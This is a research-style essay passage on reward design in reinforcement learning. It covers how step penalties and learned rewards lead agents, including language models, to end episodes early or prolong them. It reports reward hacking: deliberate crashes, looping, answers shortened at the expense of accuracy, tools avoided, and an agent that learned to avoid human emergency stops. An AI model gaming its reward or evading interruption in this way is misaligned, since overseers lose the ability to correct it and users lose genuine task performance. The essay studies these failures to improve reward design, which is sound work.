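One objection to demanding safer reward functions is that a large collision penalty would teach a beginner not to drive at all. A beginner crashes so often that not driving would be the right choice, but it would then never improve, much like the robots in front of the stepping stones. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start with a policy that already drives fairly well, or start with a small collision penalty and raise it to its proper value as the car improves.

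The second remedy, raising the collision penalty gradually, could backfire if the car is also penalized for standing still. The collision penalty would be smallest at the start of training, when the car drives worst and has the most to gain from ending the episode. In the wolf's game, a smaller penalty for hitting the rock would have given even more wolves a reason to hit it. A designer who raises the collision penalty gradually should therefore also keep the step penalties low at first.

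### What "deliberately" can mean

Many people on Chinese social media saw their own exhaustion in the wolf. One compared the sheep to promotions and bonuses that never come, and the rock to giving up on overwork. The wolf had no such thoughts, but we can still reasonably ask whether it hit the rock on purpose.

In a minimal sense, an agent crashes deliberately if training strengthened the behaviour because it ended the episode. Designers can test this by changing what the ending is worth, retraining the agent and checking whether the crashes stop. The pendulum experiment comes close to this test, because the false valley appears when per-step rewards are negative and episodes can end early, and disappears with an alive bonus. Nobody reported a similar comparison for the wolf. Bad steering would also make the wolf hit rocks, but it wouldn't alone explain why the wolf caught fewer sheep as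 training went on.

A stronger sense of "deliberately" requires the agent to predict what will follow. Many learning algorithms estimate the return from each available action, so a trained wolf might assign −1 to the rock and −2 to the chase, and choose the rock for that reason. Even then, it need not represent that the rock ends the game. The pendulum's controller makes no predictions, since it only multiplies an angle by θ. The idealised agent that Martin and colleagues analysed works out the consequences of its own death and chooses accordingly, which is closer to what people normally mean by the word.

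The minimal sense is enough to cause safety problems, because an agent can keep a learned behaviour after the conditions that rewarded it are gone. For example, the designers had to prevent the wait-then-run robot from learning to jump or lean towards its target at the last moment. In simulation, the episode would end before the bad landing, as it did when the hopping robot dived, but a real robot making the same leap would crash.

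## What happens when the per-step reward is learned?

The wolf's designers set its time penalty, but many imitation-learning algorithms infer the rewards from recordings of an expert. These learned rewards can also be negative on every step, and then ending the episode early can score better than continuing.

Adversarial imitation learning trains two neural networks against each other. Its best-known algorithm, GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), repeats three steps:

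1. The agent follows its current policy and records the states it visits and the actions it takes.
2. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the agent's steps from the expert's. For each state and action it outputs D, an estimate of the probability that the step came from the expert.
3. A formula converts D into a reward, and the agent adjusts its policy to earn more. It earns most when the discriminator mistakes its behaviour for the expert's.

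If the agent imitated the expert perfectly, the discriminator could only guess, and D would be 0.5 everywhere.

Three formulas are common in the third step:

| D | log D | −log(1 − D) | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.11 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.11 | 2.30 | 2.20 |

All three increase with D, so each gives a higher reward to whichever of two steps looks more like the expert's. But D lies between 0 and 1, so log D is negative and −log(1 − D) is positive. Suppose the delivery robot learns from recordings of 100-step deliveries, with no separate penalty for crashing, and the discriminator outputs 0.5 for every step. With log D as the reward, a delivery has an undiscounted return of about −69, and any shorter episode has a higher return. If the robot learns from the same recordings with −log(1 − D), the delivery's return is about +69, and the robot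 can get more by driving in circles.

A better discriminator may not solve the problem. Under log D, even a perfect copy of the expert's delivery returns −69. A crash on the first step brings one reward, so it scores worse than the delivery only if the discriminator gives that step a D below 0.5¹⁰⁰, about 8 × 10⁻³¹.

### Why an imitator might avoid the goal

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) traced the problem to the reward of zero that these algorithms implicitly assign after an episode ends. The positive formula had worked well on tasks where the agent has to stay alive, and researchers often used the negative one on tasks with a penalty per step. Choosing the right formula therefore gave the agent information it was supposed to learn from the expert.

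To test how much information a constant positive reward provides, researchers trained a simulated hopping robot with a discriminator that always output 0.5. The robot saw no demonstrations and received the same positive reward for every step it stayed up. It still reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions directly.

The positive formula fails when the task is to finish. In an example with three states, the expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. The agent can instead go to the second state, step back to the first once, and then follow the expert's route. The backward step earns nothing because the expert never takes it. An ideal discriminator trained against this looping agent gives D = 0.5 for the first step and 2/3 for the step into the goal, so their rewards are 0.69 and 1.10. With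 γ = 0.99, the discounted return is 1.78 for the expert's route and 2.44 for the loop. The expert's route is better only if γ is below about 0.73.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, by Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, has a version for a path of any length. It calls the pull towards prolonging episodes survival bias and the pull towards ending them termination bias. An idealised discriminator gives a reward of R for every action the expert would take and 0 for any other. Suppose the agent has copied the expert up to the last step. Finishing now gives R and ends the episode. Alternating between a wrong action and a right one forever gives

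0 + γR + 0 + γ³R + … = γR/(1 − γ²).

Looping is at least as good as finishing when γ ≥ 1 − γ², that is, when γ is at least (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. At γ = 0.99, looping is worth about 50 times as much as finishing. A real discriminator would learn to give lower scores to steps that the agent repeats too often, so the true advantage would be smaller, but the failure still happens in practice. Kostrikov and colleagues gave a simulated robot arm 600 human demonstrations of tasks with a penalty per step, such as reaching a block as quickly as possible. With the positive formula, the arm completely failed to learn the tasks.

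### One reward for every ending

The remedy is to learn the reward for the absorbing state instead of leaving it at zero. The method adds an absorbing state to the end of each finished episode, both the expert's and the agent's, and the discriminator scores it like any other state. If the expert finishes quickly and the agent takes longer, the absorbing state makes up more of the expert's data than of the agent's, so D rises for that state and finishing becomes more attractive. With this change, the robot arm learned quickly.

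Jena and colleagues object that good and bad endings lead to the same absorbing state. A delivery and a crash would then be followed by the same learned reward at every later step. At γ = 0.99, the discounted sum of those rewards is 99 times the per-step reward, so it can easily outweigh the difference between a good last step and a bad one.

They tested the objection on five small grid tasks. In two of them, only success ends the episode: the agent has to reach a goal square (Empty), or fetch a key and unlock a door on the way there (DoorKey). The other three also have a wrong way to finish:

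- **GoToDoor** has four doors. Opening any of them ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success.
- **RedBlueDoors** requires the agent to open a red door and then a blue one. Opening the blue door ends the episode even if the red one is still shut.
- **DistShift** requires the agent to cross a room to a goal, and touching lava ends the episode.

Each algorithm learned from 1,000 expert episodes of about 10 steps. The table gives the percentage of test episodes in which the agent succeeded.

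| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| log D | 100 | 100 | 93 | 83 | 85 |
| log D, with D fixed at 0.5 | 100 | 25 | 38 | 0 | 65 |
| Learned absorbing-state reward | 100 | 83 | 26 | 70 | 76 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 100 | 100 | 97 | 91 | 97 |

Because of survival bias, agents trained on the positive formula almost never finished, and their episodes ran to the time limit. With D fixed at 0.5, the agent loses 0.69 points at every step, which isolates the effect of termination bias. This penalty was enough to solve the Empty task without demonstrations. In GoToDoor, the agent went to the nearest door, whatever its colour.

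With the absorbing-state remedy, the agent succeeded on only 26% of GoToDoor episodes, about the rate it would get by opening one of the four doors at random. This fits the objection well, but Jena and colleagues tested their own version of the algorithm, which learned more slowly than the others, and that could explain part of the gap.

Under log D, a trained discriminator overcame most of the termination bias, probably because the tasks are short. A perfect 10-step imitation has a return of −6.9. An agent that copies the expert for four steps and then wrongly ends the episode on the fifth gets a lower return if D on that step is below 1/64, which is realistic. The corresponding threshold for the 100-step delivery was 8 × 10⁻³¹, so termination bias should be much harder to overcome on long tasks.

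### Is the neutral reward neutral?

Jena and colleagues recommend the third formula, log D − log(1 − D), which they call neutral because it can be positive or negative. In their idealised argument, each expert action earns R and any other action loses R. If an agent ends the episode wrongly in no more steps than the expert takes, its last action must be a non-expert one, so it always scores less than the expert. Looping also scores less, because the wrong actions now lose points.

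The formula did best in the tests, but on the last three tasks it beat log D by only 4 to 12 percentage points. Each method had three training runs, with 20 test episodes per run, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

The idealised argument also assumes that the agent gets a positive reward whenever it acts like the expert. With an ideal discriminator, the neutral reward for a step is the logarithm of how often the expert takes it divided by how often the agent does. Suppose the agent chooses equally often between two kinds of step, and the expert chooses the first 90% of the time. The agent gets log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 for the first and log(0.1/0.5) = −1.61 for the second, an average of −0.51. This average is the negative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, so it is never positive and reaches zero only when the agent matches the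 expert exactly. Until then, the neutral reward is a per-step penalty on average.

Kostrikov and colleagues had already warned about this formula, which the AIRL algorithm uses. Early in training, the discriminator easily recognises the agent, so the rewards are mostly negative and agents commonly finish early.

Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation*, describe the same problem in simulated traffic. Their discriminator usually classifies the simulated drivers correctly, so the average reward is negative. This often leads drivers to end their episodes as fast as possible, which they can do by colliding or leaving the road.

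An earlier system from the same group added a constant of 5 to every reward. But a more accurate discriminator gives lower rewards, so adding 5 then leaves drivers with less reason to avoid a collision. The newer method recalculates the constant in every round of training to keep the average reward at a chosen target. With the same driver model on two sets of traffic recordings, the collision rate fell from 1.09% to 0.67% and from 1.38% to 0.70%. Both methods add a constant, so these figures don't show how often drivers would crash without one.

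The bonus can also make driving less realistic. On the second set, the average error in a vehicle's final position grew from 8.5 to 9.1 metres, and in separate tests, raising the target too far increased the error. Konstantinidis and colleagues say the original constant leaves the best behaviour unchanged with respect to the discriminator, but this is true only when comparing episodes of equal length. The bonus helps here because the early endings are failures, but in GoToDoor it could teach the agent never to open a door.

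Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, searched for a better formula automatically. A language model proposed 200 candidates, and the search kept those that brought the agent's behaviour closest to the expert's in a simplified version of Space Invaders. With x = log D − log(1 − D), the winner was

0.5 × D × (tanh x + 1),

which always lies between 0 and 1. It beat the established formulas on two other simple games. Its advantage over −log(1 − D) is that it gives almost nothing for poor imitation. At D = 0.14, for example, it gives about 0.004 instead of 0.15. But it is never negative, so it still has a survival bias. That is useful in Space Invaders, where the player has to stay alive, and would probably be harmful in a task where the agent has to finish.

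### Looking good on a benchmark

Chirra and colleagues also found that the neutral formula did slightly better than −log(1 − D) on robot-control tasks with a fixed length of 1,000 steps, but did poorly on games that could end early. They think this is probably because its mostly negative rewards encouraged agents to end the games. The ranking of two algorithms can therefore depend on whether the test episodes have a fixed length.

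Freire and colleagues built their two three-state tests to detect this. The agent should keep going in EarlyTerm+, where rewards are positive, and stop early in EarlyTerm−, where they are negative. They ran three existing implementations of GAIL on both tests. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−, while the third did the reverse. A researcher who used only one of the tests would have judged some of these implementations excellent and others broken.

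Popular benchmarks can mislead in the same way. In CartPole, an episode ends when a pole falls over, so an algorithm that gives positive rewards for everything will learn to balance it. In MountainCar, the episode ends when a car reaches the top of a hill, so negative rewards for everything are enough. According to the documentation for imitation, a software library of these algorithms, an algorithm can solve either task by learning a single bit, the sign of the reward. An algorithm whose bias happens to suit the task may beat an unbiased one. According to the same documentation, the remedy of Kostrikov and colleagues lets every algorithm exploit the hint that episode endings give equally well, but doesn't remove it.

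The library therefore blocks training GAIL, AIRL or a preference-based algorithm on episodes of varying length by default, and it recommends fixed-length versions of the tasks. A fixed length also helps with the problem of good and bad endings. If the episode continues after a crash, the robot keeps receiving rewards in the crashed state, which the discriminator can distinguish from a completed delivery. But a fixed length can make learning harder. Chirra and colleagues didn't use it for their games because it significantly reduced performance.

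### Rewards from human comparisons

People can also teach an agent by comparing examples of its behaviour. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and trained a network to predict a reward for each step that would explain their choices. If the predicted rewards in two clips add up to A and B, the model gives the first clip a probability of

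e^A/(e^A + e^B)

of being the preferred one. Adding a constant b to every reward in clips of k steps multiplies each of these terms by e^(bk), which cancels. This is why comparisons can't determine whether an ordinary step is worth +1 or −1. If the clips had different lengths, the constant would no longer cancel, and a preference for a 100-step delivery over a 150-step one would be evidence that steps should lose points.

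In tests by Freire and colleagues, the preference-based algorithm learned nothing from comparing clips of equal length in EarlyTerm+, because every step there has the same reward and such clips always tie. It kept the random rewards it started with. In some runs these happened to produce expert behaviour, and in others the agent did no better than chance.

Christiano and colleagues shifted the predicted rewards to average zero, because the data didn't determine where zero should be. Any step worse than average then has a negative reward, so an agent doing badly could gain by ending the episode. But they had also removed all variable-length episodes, so that the endings couldn't reveal information about the task. When a simulated robot fell over, the episode continued, with a penalty for falling that the agent had to learn from the comparisons. In Atari games, the agent received no signal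 when it lost a life or the game restarted, so all of training looked like one continuous episode. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also removed the endings from its robot tasks, but used an alive bonus instead of the penalty.

Even with the restart hidden, an agent in a hopeless position might still benefit from losing the game if a fresh start offers better rewards and the learned penalty for losing is small enough.

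The problem persists when researchers keep the endings. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) uses a delivery task and notes that an agent with a poorly learned reward may avoid every ending forever, which gives it a return of minus infinity. The researchers discounted later rewards slightly, which keeps the return finite but doesn't make the agent complete the delivery.

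An ending can also affect behaviour when the learned reward is zero. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), a human expert could interrupt an agent with an emergency stop, and the agent learned an extra reward from these interruptions. When the researchers set this extra reward to zero, the agent still learned to avoid being stopped, and its task success rate collapsed, because each stop forfeited all the other rewards the agent could have earned. They fixed this by treating a stop as truncation instead of termination.

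Language models often learn from human comparisons too, through a reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the same result about constants for these reward models, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that the constant can differ for every prompt. The constant is harmless if the reward model scores each complete answer once, since every answer to a prompt then receives the same constant. Length matters again when the reward model scores each step of the reasoning and the training algorithm adds up the scores.

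Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained language models on mathematics problems with step scores of this kind, based on people's judgments of whether each step was correct. Adding up the scores made training collapse almost at once. In one example, the steps where the model planned its approach had positive scores, and the later steps where it attempted a solution had mostly negative ones. Training on such scores taught the model to plan and then stop without solving the problem.

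To stop a model from raising its return by adding more high-scoring steps, Cheng and colleagues judge an answer by its lowest-scoring step instead of the total. Models trained this way did about as well as models trained on whether the final answer was correct, and needed about 30% as many training steps. But an extra step can never raise the minimum, so writing fewer steps still has some advantage, and the failures they list include answers with only one step or none. Checking the final answer for a tenth of the problems reduced such failures further.

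## Do language-model agents stop early when each step costs them?

The language models trained by Cheng and colleagues learned to stop after planning because a learned scoring system gave their later steps negative scores. Designers also penalise steps on purpose, usually to save computing time.

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the answer ends when the model produces a special end token. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that the length of the episode is therefore part of the model's output. Unlike the delivery robot, which has to crash into something to end its episode early, a language model can end its answer at any token, usually without a catastrophe penalty.

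### Where the penalties come from

Some penalties depend on the length of the answer. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives a common formula, in which a correct answer earns 1 minus a small amount per token and a wrong answer earns 0. Other designs penalise the length of wrong answers too, or only the tokens beyond a threshold.

Agents that use tools, such as a search engine or Python interpreter, may also lose points for each call or turn. *RetroAgent* (2026), which plans how to synthesise chemicals, loses 0.05 for each turn with a tool error or no valid tool call. If it never makes a well-formed call, it gets −1.5, a lower score than for a genuine search that fails, which acts as a kind of catastrophe penalty for giving up at once.

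Another penalty keeps the model close to the version it started from. At each token, the model loses points in proportion to the logarithm of the token's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the original. The penalty can be negative for a single token, but on average it is zero or more. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) treats it as a reward at every step and adds the score for the whole answer at the end token. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) notes that the penalty for writing a passage grows with its length, while the decision to stop adds only a single term.

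### When is more effort worthwhile?

Suppose an agent would succeed with probability p if it answered now, and with probability q after k more steps. Success earns G points and each step loses c. Answering now has an expected return of pG and continuing has qG − kc, so the agent should stop when

(q − p)G < kc.

Points already lost cancel out, as they did for the robot.

Suppose an agent has a 0.20 chance of success if it answers now, and 20 more tool calls would raise that to 0.35. Success earns 1 point and each call loses 0.01. The 20 calls would add 0.15 points in expected reward but lose 0.20 in penalties, so the agent would answer now rather than make all 20. It would make all 20 rather than none if the penalty were below 0.0075 per call. Even with a penalty of 0.01, if the first five calls would raise its chance to 0.30, it should make those five and then answer.

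The result changes if only correct answers incur the penalty. Answering now is still worth 0.20, but continuing is worth 0.35 × 0.80 = 0.28, so the agent continues. Earlier calls also affect the choice under this rule. If the agent had already made 60 calls, answering now would be worth 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08 and continuing 0.35 × 0.20 = 0.07, so it would answer now.

In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) warn that a per-step penalty could make a model end its answer too early, and that a single penalty is unlikely to suit problems that need answers of different lengths. At a penalty of 0.005 points per token, a 100-token solution loses half of a 1-point reward and a 200-token solution loses all of it.

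GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, makes per-token penalties on wrong answers especially risky. It samples a group of answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four answers of 20, 40, 60 and 80 tokens are all wrong, and each token lowers the reward by 0.005. The rewards run from −0.1 to −0.4, and GRPO converts them to +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training then reinforces the shortest wrong answer most strongly. A penalty a thousand times smaller would give the same four numbers, because the division cancels its size. If the penalty applied only to correct answers, all four would score 0 and the task reward wouldn't favour any of them.

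*Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) compared the two designs on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Applying the length reward only to correct answers gave higher accuracy, as expected from this argument. It also gave shorter answers, which doesn't follow from the argument. According to the paper, rewarding short wrong answers as well weakened the incentive to shorten correct ones.

### Answers that became too short

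The evidence on language models is thin, especially for agents that use tools. *CARE-PO* (2026) notes that researchers have studied ways to reduce reasoning tokens much more than ways to reduce tool calls.

*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) provides one of the clearest results. It used GRPO to train a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.005 per token whether or not the answer was correct. The table compares the model before this training and after 50 training steps on four sets of arithmetic problems. The returns are calculated from the reported accuracy and length, and leave out the penalty for drifting from the original model.

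| Problems | Accuracy | Average tokens | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 53.9% → 35.6% | 78.4 → 29.4 | 0.15 → 0.21 |
| GSM-Hard | 15.3% → 8.1% | 97.3 → 39.5 | −0.33 → −0.12 |
| MultiArith | 97.8% → 83.9% | 41.3 → 17.7 | 0.77 → 0.75 |
| SVAMP | 64.3% → 54.3% | 40.1 → 16.6 | 0.44 → 0.46 |

On GSM8K, shorter answers raised the model's return by 0.245 points and lower accuracy reduced it by 0.183, so the return rose even though the model solved fewer problems correctly. On GSM-Hard, the average return was negative throughout, so ending every answer immediately would have scored higher, at about 0, than the model did before or after training.

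The MultiArith results fit the stopping rule less well. The return reached 0.78 after 30 steps, then fell below its starting value as the answers kept getting shorter. The model may have learned a general habit of answering briefly from harder problems and applied it to easy ones, where a few more tokens would have been worthwhile.

The experiment has no comparison run without the length penalty, and answers can shrink for other reasons. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), plain GRPO with no length penalty reduced answers almost to nothing, apparently because short answers earned enough reward. Still, *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar decline under a fixed length penalty. Its model, which generates search queries, briefly coped with little visible reasoning, but as the penalty continued, the reasoning shrank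 too fast for the model to keep its queries relevant.

### Tools that went unused

Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAAS*, trained language models to answer questions using a search engine. When the reward depended only on the answer, the models soon searched for almost every question, and eventually about half of their searches came after they had found enough evidence. When a fixed penalty on searches was added, searching fell sharply, accuracy dropped below that of the model trained without the penalty, and training collapsed at around step 250. This is better evidence than the arithmetic experiment because it includes a run without the penalty.

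Their remedy penalises searches only when the answer is fully correct. If the model can often answer a question without searching, it loses points for every search. If it needs to search, it loses points only for searches beyond the smallest number that led to a correct answer. The penalty starts only once accuracy has stopped improving. With this delay, a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 45.8% accuracy and 1.13 searches per question, compared with 40.9% and 0.95 when the penalty applied from the start. Like the wolf, a model that hasn't yet learned to use its tools gains less from continuing, so the same penalty is more likely to make it stop.

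*S1-VL* (2026) reports a more extreme failure. Its model can write Python code to crop or mark an image before answering a question about it, but under the original reward it ended up never doing so. That reward was a weighted sum of scores for a correct answer (0.5), consistent reasoning (0.3) and efficient tool use (0.2). Zero or one tool call earned the full efficiency score, and further calls reduced it.

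The efficiency score doesn't fully explain this, because the first call carried no efficiency penalty. But any call also triggered a check on whether the cropped image was useful, which made a high consistency score harder to get. Answering without a call skipped this check, so the model was avoiding a risk that came with the first call rather than a fixed penalty for making it.

The revised reward gives no efficiency points for zero calls, reduces the weight of efficiency to 0.1 and adds a bonus of 0.1 for using the tool at least once. With full marks for everything else, a correct answer now scores 0.8 without the tool, 1.0 with one call and 0.9 with the maximum of eight. The change stopped the collapse, but it also rewards an unnecessary call on a question the model could answer by looking.

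Agents can also avoid tools when using them carries no penalty. In *OpenReward* (2025), a model that judges long answers avoided its tools and guessed after the researchers removed a reward for choosing the right tool.

### Penalties that removed wasted steps

If extra steps don't improve the chance of success, a penalty can remove them without harming accuracy. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) used a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and subtracted 0.05 per tool call from correct answers only. A 7-billion-parameter model's average fell from 6.83 calls to 2.77, and its accuracy remained comparable. The penalty counted at most 16 calls, so a correct answer always scored at least 0.2, more than any wrong answer.

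Length penalties can work too. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) tested a penalty of up to 0.5 points on a task with only two possible answers. Average length fell from 114.5 to 16.7 tokens, while accuracy rose from 88.7% to 91.9%. The paper suggests that such a penalty may be harder to balance in long-form writing. In *VIKI-R* (2025), where a model plans the actions of several robots, a step penalty raised accuracy on familiar kinds of task from 8% to 96%. Without the penalty, the plans were on average about two steps longer than the reference plans.

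Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, argue that the penalty for tool calls should depend on how hard the question is for the model. In their design, if 90% of the model's attempts at a question fail, the penalty can remove at most 10% of the reward for a correct answer. If every attempt succeeds, it can remove almost all of the reward. Compared with plain GRPO, this design reduced tool calls by 18% to 25% and improved average performance on all three models tested. But the comparison doesn't include a uniform penalty, so it doesn't show that varying the penalty caused the improvement.

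### Why failure can make answers longer

Fatemi and colleagues describe an opposite effect in PPO, a training algorithm that spreads the final reward backwards over an answer's tokens. A parameter λ, commonly 0.95, sets how quickly the credit or blame fades towards earlier tokens. If a wrong answer gets −0.5 and the predicted reward was 0, the last token receives −0.5, the one 50 tokens earlier receives about −0.04, and the total is about −10 for any long answer. PPO averages this total over the answer's length, which gives −0.01 per token for 1,000 tokens and −0.001 for 10,000. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is therefore smaller for longer wrong answers.

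The effect comes from the algorithm rather than the reward, since without discounting a wrong answer returns −0.5 whatever its length. Training is likely to lengthen answers because the end token receives the largest penalty, which makes the model less likely to stop there. This is a more direct reason to expect longer answers than their smaller loss, which doesn't prove that training will produce them.

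To test the idea, Fatemi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so the final reward was always −0.5. The loss fell as the answers grew longer. This fits the analysis, but the test covered only one model and four problems, and the correlation doesn't show which caused the other.

GRPO had the opposite result on four unsolvable problems. Every answer scored 0, so subtracting the average left only the penalty for drifting from the original model to learn from. Answers quickly shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. Fatemi and colleagues think this was probably because short answers incur less of that penalty, which would make it a nearly pure case of termination-seeking. The explanation is incomplete, though, because a model that hadn't changed would have incurred no penalty at any length.

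### Other reasons for stopping

An agent may also stop because the task is hopeless. Continuing would then achieve nothing, so q equals p in the stopping rule, and even a tiny step penalty makes stopping the better choice.

Designers can also reward a model for declining to answer. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) analyses a model that gets a fixed reward for abstaining and should abstain when its expected reward from continuing is lower. If abstaining earned 0.4, the agent with the 20 tool calls would abstain even without a penalty for each call, because the calls would raise its chance of success only to 0.35. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation* (2025) rewards abstention to stop models from answering before the user has given them all the details.

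A designer can distinguish these causes by retraining the agent without the step penalty. If the agent was stopping early to avoid the penalty, it should now take more steps and succeed more often. If it stopped because it couldn't make progress, its success rate would not improve. If it stopped to get the abstention reward, it might still abstain.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which the model qwen3.7-max stopped too soon on a research project. It proposed a hypothesis, said it was ready for its next instruction, and ended the run after four turns and about 65 seconds without writing any code. Its closing message suggests that it was waiting for someone to tell it to continue, which a lower penalty per turn wouldn't fix.

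## How large must the catastrophe penalty be?

The delivery robot's break-even penalty of 100 applies to one starting point. A robot that starts further away or takes a wrong turn incurs more step penalties. To rule out deliberate crashes, the catastrophe penalty must exceed the total step penalty for continuing safely from any state the agent can reach. This assumes that actions have deterministic outcomes and that the agent can avoid the catastrophe by acting correctly.

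To see why this is enough, suppose a policy drives the robot around for 30 steps and then crashes it, when the robot could have carried on safely. If carrying on would have lost fewer than P points, a policy that does so has a higher return, so the policy that crashes can't be the best one. The same comparison works in any other state.

If each step loses at most c points and the task lasts at most T steps, the remaining cost is never more than cT. With discounting and no time limit, it is never more than c/(1 − γ). For c = 1, a penalty above these amounts is therefore large enough:

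| Longest time remaining | No discounting | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 100 | 95.2 | 63.4 | 10 |
| 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 632 | 100 | 10 |
| No limit | No finite amount | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |

Designers often raise the discount factor to make an agent more far-sighted, but this can make an adequate penalty too small. At γ = 0.99, a penalty of 150 is enough for a task of any length. At γ = 0.999, an agent with 1,000 steps left would lose 632 points by carrying on and only 150 by crashing, so it should crash.

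The rows with a time limit apply only if reaching the limit ends the task. If the limit only truncates the episode, the bottom row applies.

A reward for success lowers the penalty needed, as it did for the robot. In *Curriculum-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Far-Range Rocket Landing* (2026), a successful landing earns at least 40 points and a crash loses at least 15. The penalties at each decision total at most about 0.915. Suppose the rocket incurred that maximum every time, earned nothing for approaching the landing site, and had no discounting applied to its rewards. The mildest crash would then score better than landing only if the landing were more than (15 + 40)/0.915, or about 60, decisions away. The rocket also earns points for progress, which further favors continuing the flight.

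### Two meanings of "worst case"

Suppose the robot works on an open floor of 61 by 41 squares, with its goal in one corner. It moves one square at a time, along a row or a column, and can crash anywhere. The opposite corner is 60 + 40 = 100 steps from the goal, so a robot that drives efficiently loses at most 100 more points from any square. Without discounting, any penalty above 100 therefore makes crashing worse than driving to the goal.

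A designer who doesn't know the shortest routes might instead work out the most the robot could lose by driving badly. A robot that sweeps along every row before arriving needs 2,500 steps. One that drives in circles until a 10,000-step time limit loses 10,000 points.

The figure of 100 is the total reward lost from the worst state under the best safe policy, and it determines what the best policy does. The larger figures are the losses under bad policies. They are often easier to calculate, since c/(1 − γ) requires no knowledge of the floor plan. They also protect untrained agents such as the robot in the corridor, for which a penalty of 150 was too small. If the penalty exceeds the reward lost by driving as badly as possible, crashing is never an improvement.

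Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, take the worst-policy approach for tasks without discounting. When outcomes are certain, they prove that the best policy is safe if the penalty exceeds

D(r_max − r_min).

Here r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest rewards, and D is the longest time to the end of the episode under any policy that eventually ends it. The reward of zero after the episode counts too, so r_max − r_min is 1 for the robot. The policies here always take the same action in the same square. Such a policy would loop forever if it returned to a square, so the longest route to the end visits each square once, and D is 2,500.

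They also state that any smaller penalty makes the best policy unsafe, but that is wrong when a short safe route exists. On the open floor, a penalty of 101 is enough, so the formula's penalty is about 25 times larger than necessary.

Because D is hard to calculate, the algorithm estimates the penalty during training. It records the lowest and highest values the agent has assigned to any state and uses the difference between them as the penalty. If the robot's estimates range from −100 to 0, for example, the penalty is 100. The recorded minimum can fall but never rise, so a period of bad driving early in training can leave the penalty larger than a skilled robot needs.

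They tried this on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without touching any hazards. Over 10 runs, the robot trained this way hit hazards much less often than robots trained with three standard methods, but earned lower returns. The robot was rewarded for moving towards its goal, so the other methods' failures look like risky shortcuts rather than attempts to escape a step penalty. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) presents the same rule as an addition to any reinforcement learning algorithm, with no new settings to tune.

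### Failures that take time

A crash can happen well after the decision that causes it. For example, a car may be travelling too fast to stop before it reaches a pedestrian. The car is then in an irrecoverable state, because nothing the driver does can prevent the collision. Discounting reduces the weight the agent gives to a later penalty, so a penalty that would deter an immediate crash may not deter the agent from entering such a state.

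Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, work out how much larger the penalty must be. They assume that an irrecoverable state leads to failure within H steps, whatever the agent does. After failing, the agent stays in the failed state and loses C points at every step forever. Their Lemma 3.1 compares the worst result of a safe action with the best result of an unsafe one:

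1. After a safe action, the agent can stay safe forever. At worst it receives r_min at every step, which is worth r_min/(1 − γ).
2. After an unsafe action, the agent at best receives r_max for H steps and then −C at every later step. This is worth [r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ]/(1 − γ).

The safe action is certain to be better if the first value is larger than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − γ and rearranging gives

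C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

With rewards between −1 and 0, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, C must exceed 1/0.99¹⁰, or about 1.106. This looks small because the agent loses C again at every step. The discounted losses add up to C/(1 − γ), so a designer who ends the episode at the failure needs a single penalty of about 111, which is 100 times C.

The table gives the one-off penalty the lemma requires when rewards lie between −1 and 0:

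| Longest delay before failure | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 10 steps | 28.7 | 111 | 1,010 |
| 50 steps | 1,940 | 165 | 1,051 |
| 100 steps | 376,000 | 273 | 1,105 |

With no delay, the lemma gives a minimum penalty of c/(1 − γ). An agent with a low discount factor then needs the smallest penalty, because it gives little weight to the future step costs it would avoid by terminating. With a delay of 100 steps, the same agent needs by far the largest penalty, because it also gives almost no weight to the failure.

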